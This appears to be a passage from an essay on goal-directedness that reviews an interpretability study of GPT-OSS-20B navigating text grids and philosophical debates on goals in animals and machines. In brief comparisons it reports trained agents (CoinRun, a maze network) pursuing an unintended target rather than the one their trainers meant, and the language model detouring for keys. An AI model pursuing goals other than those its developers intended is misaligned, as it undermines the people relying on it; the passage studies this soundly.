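Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the behaviour and internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text map with symbols for walls, open squares, its position and a goal square, and told it to reach the goal by the shortest route, one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from empty rooms to mazes.

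The model chose the best available move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. The figure was 100 per cent in empty rooms and 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid, swapping its rows and columns, or exchanging the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference. The model's success therefore did not depend on the goal being in a familiar position, whereas the CoinRun agents' success did.

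Keys had a stronger effect. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. Without the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its inefficient moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it picked up a key lying on one of them in 67.3 per cent of runs.

The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games because of its training. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained how keys and doors worked and stressed that the model had to pick up the key before opening a door. A person who read that might also pick up a key just in case.

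To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that reads information from the model's activity. Just before the model began to reason about its move, the probe could identify about 70 per cent of the squares correctly, and 75.7 per cent on 11 by 11 grids. A simpler probe, limited to linear combinations of the activity, identified 39.1 per cent on those grids. The first probe recognised the goal square in 83 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the size of the grid, but also mislabelled squares near it. Even on the largest grids, its best guess was on average less than two steps from the goal.

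The activity changed as the model reasoned. The accuracy of the probe for the whole map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the model reasoned, this second probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

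Arghal and colleagues also asked whether the model's mistakes came from a wrong map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map that the probe decoded, which might mean that the model was pursuing its goal with poor information. But across grid sizes, about 87 per cent of all moves were right for the real grid and only 82.5 per cent for the decoded one. Also, two of the four possible moves are often equally good in open space, so many mistaken moves would fit a wrong map by chance.

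The evidence is weakest on whether the activity that the probes read causes the model's moves. The researchers copied activity from runs in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, as Mini and colleagues had done with the cheese. Copying it into one layer of the network never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying it into every layer at once did change the move when it was done at some positions in the text. But when those positions describe the grid, this is much like giving the model another map to read. The activity that the probes read may be a by-product of the process that chooses the move.

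The target was also always the square marked G, so the probe may have found the letter's location rather than the model's destination. Researchers could mark two squares on each grid and change only the instruction about which one to reach. If some of the model's internal activity tracked the instructed square, and altering that activity changed the model's route, that would be much better evidence of a represented goal.

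### The case against looking for goals inside

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no test can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their argument concerns behavioural tests, such as judging whether a mouse is after cheese by how well that hypothesis predicts its moves. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, and we can't distinguish a searching mouse from a wandering one. Goals can also be more or less specific. A mouse may be after any cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese to eat now, and the list of such possibilities is endless.

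They object to looking inside for two main reasons. Different systems may pursue the same goal by quite different internal means, and a goal may depend partly on the world outside the system. For example, a mouse could be searching for cheese while registering only that it is searching for something yellow.

To illustrate the first objection, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's connections which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

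This experiment seems to show less than they suggest. The tasks were to sort points into classes, so on Butlin's account the networks had no goals to find. The classifier also had to find one pattern that held across hundreds of separately trained networks. Mini and colleagues instead studied one network, observed how its activity changed as the cheese moved, and then altered that activity. The fly researchers found that the same patch of activity stood for different headings in different flies, but they could still redirect each fly. If systems differ inside, investigators may have to start again with each one, but that doesn't mean there is nothing to find.

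The objection about the outside world is harder to answer. Editing the maze network can't show whether the channels stand for cheese, for a reward or for a small yellow patch, since these always occurred together. Researchers can separate some of these possibilities by changing the objects in the maze, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested. Researchers who claim that an agent represents a goal should therefore say which alternatives their experiments ruled out.

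Rajcic and Søgaard also cite recordings of mouse brain cells that tracked how far the animal had got through a task. They conclude that the mice need not represent the goal explicitly. They may be right, but finding cells that track progress does not rule out other cells that represent the goal.

They recommend putting agents into realistic simulations with other agents and watching how their behaviour develops. This is a sensible way to check whether an agent is safe to use. But if a represented goal and a set of triggers would lead to the same actions in the simulation, watching those actions would not show which one produced them.

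### Goals that can be combined

Abel and Ho think goals are inner representations whose most distinctive feature, besides controlling behaviour, is that they can be combined. Someone who wants to run a marathon and also wants to avoid injury can form the goal of running it without getting injured. They will still train, but increase the distance gradually.

Combining goals is different from combining behaviours. Suppose a rat has learned one route that collects a small blue cheese on the way to a large cheese, and another that collects a small pink one. If it averaged the two routes, it might walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals and then work out a route.

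Researchers could test an agent that follows instructions by training it on each pair from a set of three targets and then asking for all three. If it succeeded with many new combinations, it would be hard to explain its behaviour as a set of separately learned routes. If it failed, it might still represent each goal but be bad at planning.

Abel and Ho also distinguish the form of a goal from its meaning. The goal of eating out less leads to much the same behaviour as the goal of cooking at home more, but the second is easier to plan for because one can start by thinking of a dish. Behaviour alone may therefore show roughly what an agent's goal is without showing how the agent represents it.

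The form also limits which goals a system can have. Abel and Ho describe an earlier proof that some goals can't be expressed as a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a robot passes two pillars, returning to the middle of the aisle in between. Its owner will accept left of both or right of both, but not one of each. If each choice has its own reward, the totals for left–left and right–right have the same sum as those for left–right and right–left, because both sums contain the same four rewards. The two acceptable routes therefore can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. The owner could state this goal in a one-sentence instruction, but a trainer would need a reward that also depended on the robot's earlier choice.

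### The prompt, the network and the training

An artificial agent's "goal" may mean the goal in its instructions, a goal that some state of its network encodes, or an end that its training has fixed. The three can differ, as they did when the language model's instructions specified one square and the model took a detour for a key.

| Agent | What its instructions specified | What researchers found inside | What its training rewarded, and what it did |
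|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Nothing | The moved-coin test concerned only its behaviour. | Training rewarded reaching the coin. The agent moved right. |
| Maze network | Nothing, though it could see the cheese | Channels that track the cheese. Editing them partly redirects the agent. | Training rewarded reaching the cheese. The agent went to the cheese or to the top right-hand corner. |
| GPT-OSS-20B in a grid | To reach the marked square by the shortest route | Approximate positions of the agent and the square. Editing one layer had no effect on its moves. | Its general training was not specific to these grids. It usually made good moves, but keys distracted it. |

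A goal stated in the prompt is the easiest to establish, because anyone can read it, but it is evidence about the input, not about what the network has done with it. If changing the instruction reliably changes where the agent goes, and the agent can get there by different routes, it is a varying-goal system, and something inside it must differ depending on the instruction. To find a represented goal, researchers still have to locate that internal difference and alter it while keeping the instruction the same.

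A goal fixed by training may not correspond to any single state, and may show up only when circumstances change. An agent that follows instructions can also have such goals. A delivery robot might accept any destination its owner names but always avoid ramps, because ramps reduced its reward in training. Changing the destination would not remove that habit.

These experiments used small networks or models that have since been surpassed. Arghal and colleagues also tested agents on grids they could see only in part. Both GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, which the researchers describe as a frontier model, kept retracing their steps and walking into dead ends they had already seen. AI companies have since released much more capable models, so these failures don't show what current agents can do. Even if a stronger model finished every grid without a wasted move, researchers would still have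 to change something inside it to learn whether it represents the square it is heading for.

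## Deciding what to say of the system

Suppose researchers changed something inside a language model, and the model then headed for a different square. They could say that the model contains a state that represents its destination, but not yet that the model *wants* to get there. People often confuse these two claims with each other and with two weaker ones.

### Four claims about one behaviour

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A case that supports this claim but not the next |
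|---|---|---|
| The behaviour tends towards an outcome. | The same result from different starting points | A marble settling at the bottom of a bowl |
| The system has that outcome as a goal. | Corrections for disturbances that would otherwise have prevented the outcome, with no explanation as simple as the marble's | A bacterium swimming towards oxygen |
| A part of the system represents the goal. | One inner state that can bring about the outcome by different behaviours, and that redirects the system when somebody alters it | A fruit fly holding a course |
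| The system itself wants the outcome. | Signs that the goal competes with the system's other goals and draws on whatever the system knows | |

The last claim is about the whole system. Okasha draws a similar distinction for vision, between the part of the brain that processes the light from an oncoming car and the person who sees the car and steps back. Evidence of a want therefore has to show that the goal affects what the person or animal does generally. For example, a cook who wants an ingredient will put off other jobs to get it and use whatever they know about which shops are open.

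Experiments with devalued and free rewards can provide some of this evidence. Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment can test a hypothesis about an animal's beliefs and desires in isolation, because every test relies on other assumptions. Heyes and Dickinson replied that they had never assumed a single test would settle the matter. So even good experiments leave some room for judgement about the fourth claim.

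The four claims don't form a strict hierarchy either. In *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, Castelfranchi (2022) points out that people have goals they can only wait for, such as a sunny day, so someone can want an outcome that their behaviour does nothing to bring about. The table only lists the claims in the order in which an observer usually gets the evidence.

### A target that the person does not want

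Eye movements are a case where the third claim is true and the fourth is false. Psychologists sometimes ask people to stare at a point and, when a light flashes to one side, to look the opposite way. People usually manage this, but sometimes their eyes jump to the light and they have to correct the mistake.

Activity in the superior colliculus, a region of the midbrain, helps determine where the eyes go. Each patch of activity specifies the size and direction of a gaze shift. If the head is free to move, different combinations of eye and head movement can produce the same shift, while activity in a neighbouring patch produces a slightly different one. The activity therefore does well on Ward's test. When someone who wants to look away from a light looks at it instead, part of their brain represents looking at the light as the goal.

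It seems better to say that the goal of looking at the light belonged to a part of the person than to insist that the person briefly wanted to look at it. Nothing else they did or said suggests that they wanted to, and they treated the movement as an error.

A piece on OUPblog compares a dog called Border, who seems to seek her owner's cooperation, with a robot that helps to separate a lame sheep from a flock. An observer might credit both with beliefs about what the human wants. We can ask the robot's designer how it works, and with a person, including a child, we can rely on language, but neither is possible with the dog.

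### Whether there is a line to find

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that nothing sharply separates systems that really have goals from those that only behave as if they did. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he defined intentional systems as those whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Coyne (2023), in *Intentional systems*, quotes his remark that calling them this does not mean that they "really have beliefs and desires". To take this "intentional stance" towards a chess computer, for example, we assume that it wants to win, then work out its best move and predict that it will make it. According to Stephen Stich in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it is rational.

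Okasha thinks Dennett may well be right that there is no sharp line, since most biological attributes come in degrees. There can still be clear cases on either side, just as some people are clearly tall although nobody can say exactly where tallness begins. Okasha also argues that no experiment could distinguish an animal that really had intentions from one that only appeared to in every respect. That is true of experiments that test only behaviour, but an engineer who opened up the two warehouse robots would find a stored destination in only one of them. Dennett could say that this just lets us make more predictions, such as what will happen if the engineer changes the stored destination, but then what we should say about a system depends partly on what is inside it.

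Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, broadly agrees with Dennett but thinks he makes the intentional stance too easy to adopt. Chemical explanations go deeper than explanations by thoughts and wants, and in principle they can be more precise, so Bennett asks why we should ever prefer the latter. If the only answer is that we are free to choose, we may as well say that a thermostat closed its switch because it wanted the room to be at 65 degrees.

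Bennett holds that goal talk is legitimate when it unites behaviour that no single mechanism covers. A predator may run, dig, swim or keep still to catch a rabbit, and may find it by sight, smell or sound. No chemical description will group these episodes together and leave out everything else the animal does with the same muscles. We can group them by saying that the animal wants the rabbit, and can also predict that it will go after the rabbit *somehow*. But if we discovered one simple connection between the position of a fly and the movement of a chameleon's tongue, Bennett thinks most people would conclude that they had been wrong to explain the movement by what the chameleon wanted.

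Uniting the episodes isn't quite enough, because what they have in common could be a coincidence. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* gives the example of a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are exactly the cities he knows whose governments use a ward system. It is true that Joe hates every ward-system city he knows, but this doesn't explain why he hates Detroit or give any reason to expect him to hate the next such city he visits. Similarly, an animal might by luck contain many mechanisms that all bring it food. Bennett therefore requires that there be a reason why the mechanisms occur together. Natural selection could provide one, and so could the animal's ability to learn what works.

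The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that the condition rules out explaining a creature's behaviour by its goals merely because the creature has only one way of catching flies. Bennett replies that if the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, few people will feel strongly that thoughts and wants guide it. But he says that if it makes that movement in response to many different clues, it meets the condition, because the clues have nothing in common except that they are evidence of a fly.

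This is a good reply about wants, but the condition is less suitable for deciding whether a *part* of a system represents a goal. One short equation describes most of the turns a fruit fly makes to hold its course, so Bennett would probably be reluctant to say that the fly wants to go north. Yet researchers can redirect the fly by using a laser to move the activity that sets its course. These conclusions are compatible because Bennett's condition concerns the fourth claim and the laser experiment concerns the third.

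Bennett also uses his condition to decide *which* want to attribute. Suppose a monkey gives its leopard call. It might want the others to climb trees, or it might want them to believe that a leopard is nearby. If it sometimes calls when all the others are already in trees, wanting them to climb can't fully explain its calls. But we could still say that it wants them to be in trees, whether they have to climb or stay put. We would need to mention their beliefs only if the situations in which it called had nothing simpler in common, for instance because its companions had several different ways of using the information. Bennett doubts that we will ever have such evidence about a nonhuman animal.

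### Whether even people have goals

The biologist David McFarland went further than any of these philosophers. In the debate published in *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (Montefiore and Noble 1989), he questioned whether the scientific study of animal behaviour needs the idea of goal-directed behaviour. Okasha reports that McFarland argued that even human behaviour is not truly goal-directed, and that natural selection has programmed us to believe it is.

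McFarland's later book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* distinguishes three kinds of system, which a blog post called *Guilty Robots* (2009) summarises. A goal-achieving system can change what it does, for example by stopping, once it has reached its goal. A goal-seeking system works towards a goal that nothing in it represents. In a goal-directed system, a representation of the goal guides the behaviour. Another post, *Goal attaining systems* (2011), gives a doorbell buzzer as an example of a goal-achieving system and a marble in a bowl as an example of a goal-seeking one. It classes thermostats, along with human planning, as goal-directed.

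How we classify these examples depends heavily on what we mean by "representation". If the setting of a dial is enough, a thermostat ranks with a person planning a holiday and above a bacterium. If representing a goal requires beliefs and desires that fit what we know about the brain, McFarland's 1989 view suggests that the third group may be empty. Okasha thinks McFarland doubted human goals because he could not see how to reconcile everyday talk of beliefs and desires with neuroscience.

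The philosopher Alan Montefiore disagreed. According to the publisher's summary of the book he edited with Noble, he argued that we can't explain the meaningful use of language without such concepts. The editors' introduction illustrates the difficulty, since it opens with a statement of what the volume is "intended" to do. This is awkward for McFarland but doesn't refute him, because people might be unable to stop saying something false.

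A better reply is that neuroscience now counts less against goals than McFarland supposed. Researchers have found cells in flies whose activity sets a target for steering. This finding removes one reason for thinking that no brain state could function as a goal, though it does not establish that people have desires as we ordinarily understand them.

### Goals as something observers add

A milder doubt is that observers may be adding the goals, by grouping processes that only look purposeful. Okasha gives three reasons to take this seriously. Most biologists don't use "goal-directed" as a technical term, although neuroscientists and psychologists do. The processes philosophers call goal-directed have very different explanations, so knowing how a salamander regrows a leg does not help explain how a salmon finds its stream. Psychologists have also found that people readily see purposes where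 there are none.

The psychological evidence could support either side. *'Obsessed with goals'* (2007) describes a strong tendency, from early in life, to interpret others' actions as goal-directed, and argues that this helps people predict behaviour and learn from one another. A tendency that helps with prediction must often detect something real, even if it is sometimes wrong.

Evolutionary biologists often write as if an animal were trying to have as many surviving offspring as possible. Okasha thinks this metaphor works because an animal's traits have usually evolved to serve that one end, which gives the animal a real "unity of purpose" rather like that of a sensible person. On his account, the metaphor fails when that unity is missing. For example, some males of the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry a version of the X chromosome whose genes destroy sperm that carry a Y. These males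 produce far fewer working sperm than others do, and the benefit goes to the chromosome, so it would only confuse a biologist to ask what the fly was trying to achieve.

### Functions, expectations and goals

Castelfranchi thinks psychologists often make the opposite mistake to McFarland's, by attributing all behaviour that looks purposeful to conscious or unconscious intentions. Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006) define a goal as an inner representation of a state of the world that can guide an agent's behaviour towards that state and has the function of doing so. A behaviour can instead have a mere function, which nothing in the agent represents.

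He also describes an in-between case, in which a driver who brakes out of habit expects the car to slow down. The situation triggers the action, and the expectation comes with it. If the car slows, the habit gets stronger. An agent pursuing a goal instead starts with the goal, compares it with how things are, and looks for an action that would reduce the difference. So an agent may represent a result and act in a way that usually brings it about without having that result as its goal. For example, people who behave decently avoid feeling guilty, and this may reinforce their behaviour, but their goal is usually to avoid doing wrong.

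Brain activity that predicts a reward could be only an expectation. To show that the activity specifies a goal, researchers would have to change it and see whether the animal then tried to get something else.

Castelfranchi's scheme has more trouble with simple organisms. He describes functions as ends that do not regulate the behaviour. But a bacterium regulates its swimming, apparently without representing where it is going, so it doesn't fit well as a case of either a function or a represented goal. Barandiaran and Rama's account of goals as temporary attractors would accommodate it. Castelfranchi could reasonably answer that he prefers a narrower use of "goal", but he would still need another word for what the bacterium has that a door stop lacks.

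### Agency without representation

Some philosophers go further and call the bacterium an agent. Tyler Burge holds that a single-celled organism's swimming is a primitive kind of action, because the whole organism coordinates its parts in a way that serves its needs. Digestion also serves those needs, but it happens in the organism and is not something the organism does. Burge holds that representation begins only later, with perception.

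Fermín Fulda argues that assuming agency requires cognition forces a bad choice between treating bacteria as mere machines and treating them as thinkers. He proposes instead that an agent is something that can respond to the opportunities its surroundings offer, and that agency comes in degrees. But oxygen, for example, is an opportunity only for something that already has a use for it or a goal of reaching it. An account that starts from opportunities may therefore take for granted the goals it was supposed to explain.

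The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill notes that some philosophers explain actions by impersonal facts, such as what has happened in the past, while others explain them by beliefs and desires. He argues that these accounts describe two different kinds of purposive action, and that neither fits every case. On that view, someone who calls a bacterium an agent need not be attributing to it the kind of purposive action we attribute to a cook.

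The choice of words can also have ethical consequences. The philosopher Tom Regan argued that an animal has rights if it is the "subject of a life", which involves having beliefs, desires, feelings and a sense of the future, and acting to satisfy its desires. This requires the fourth claim and a good deal more. Paul Taylor required only something like the second claim. He thought that every living thing, conscious or not, deserves moral consideration because its activities are directed at its own good. He did not extend this to ordinary machines, whose ends come from the people who made them. Neither philosopher makes the third claim decisive. Finding a goal signal in a fly would not be enough to give it rights on Regan's view, and Taylor would grant it moral consideration without one.

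### Three common mistakes

One mistake is to infer a represented goal from flexible behaviour. The piping plover, a shore bird, may pretend to have a broken wing when a predator comes near, and lead the predator away from its chicks. The display varies with the predator's position and movement. Okasha reports that the biologist Carolyn Ristau takes this precision as evidence that the bird wants to draw the intruder away. She may be right, but precision alone does not show that. A bird that always kept the intruder in view and moved away from its chicks might do almost as well. A more informative test would be whether a plover tries something quite different after its display fails.

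The reverse mistake is to deny that an animal has a goal because nobody has found a representation of it. In 2015, nobody knew which cells set a fruit fly's course, but it would have been wrong to conclude that a fly walking steadily in one direction had no goal. The cells existed, and even without them, a fly that returned to its course after every disturbance would have been directing its behaviour at something.

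People also mistake what a system was designed or evolved to do for the system's own goal. Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist may say that they want the queen's offspring to be raised instead. Okasha accepts this as a way of describing what the behaviour is *for*, but he thinks the bee is only following its hormones and has no such desire. That is plausible for egg-eating, though it tells us little about a bee flying to a feeder. Similarly, the people who trained the CoinRun agents wanted them to collect the coin, but it would have been a mistake to assume that the agents were pursuing it too.

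Sometimes people attribute a goal to a process when nothing has that goal. Richer (2021), in *Will AI create a new form of life?*, criticises the physicist Max Tegmark for calling the increase of entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, the "goal" of thermodynamics. Entropy tends to increase, but this is a result that people describe, and nothing corrects its course to reach it.

A behaviour may even serve another animal's ends. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. Every evening, an infected ant climbs to the top of a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a grazing sheep is more likely to swallow it. The climb has a function, but it benefits the fluke, and nobody would say that the ant wants a sheep to eat it.
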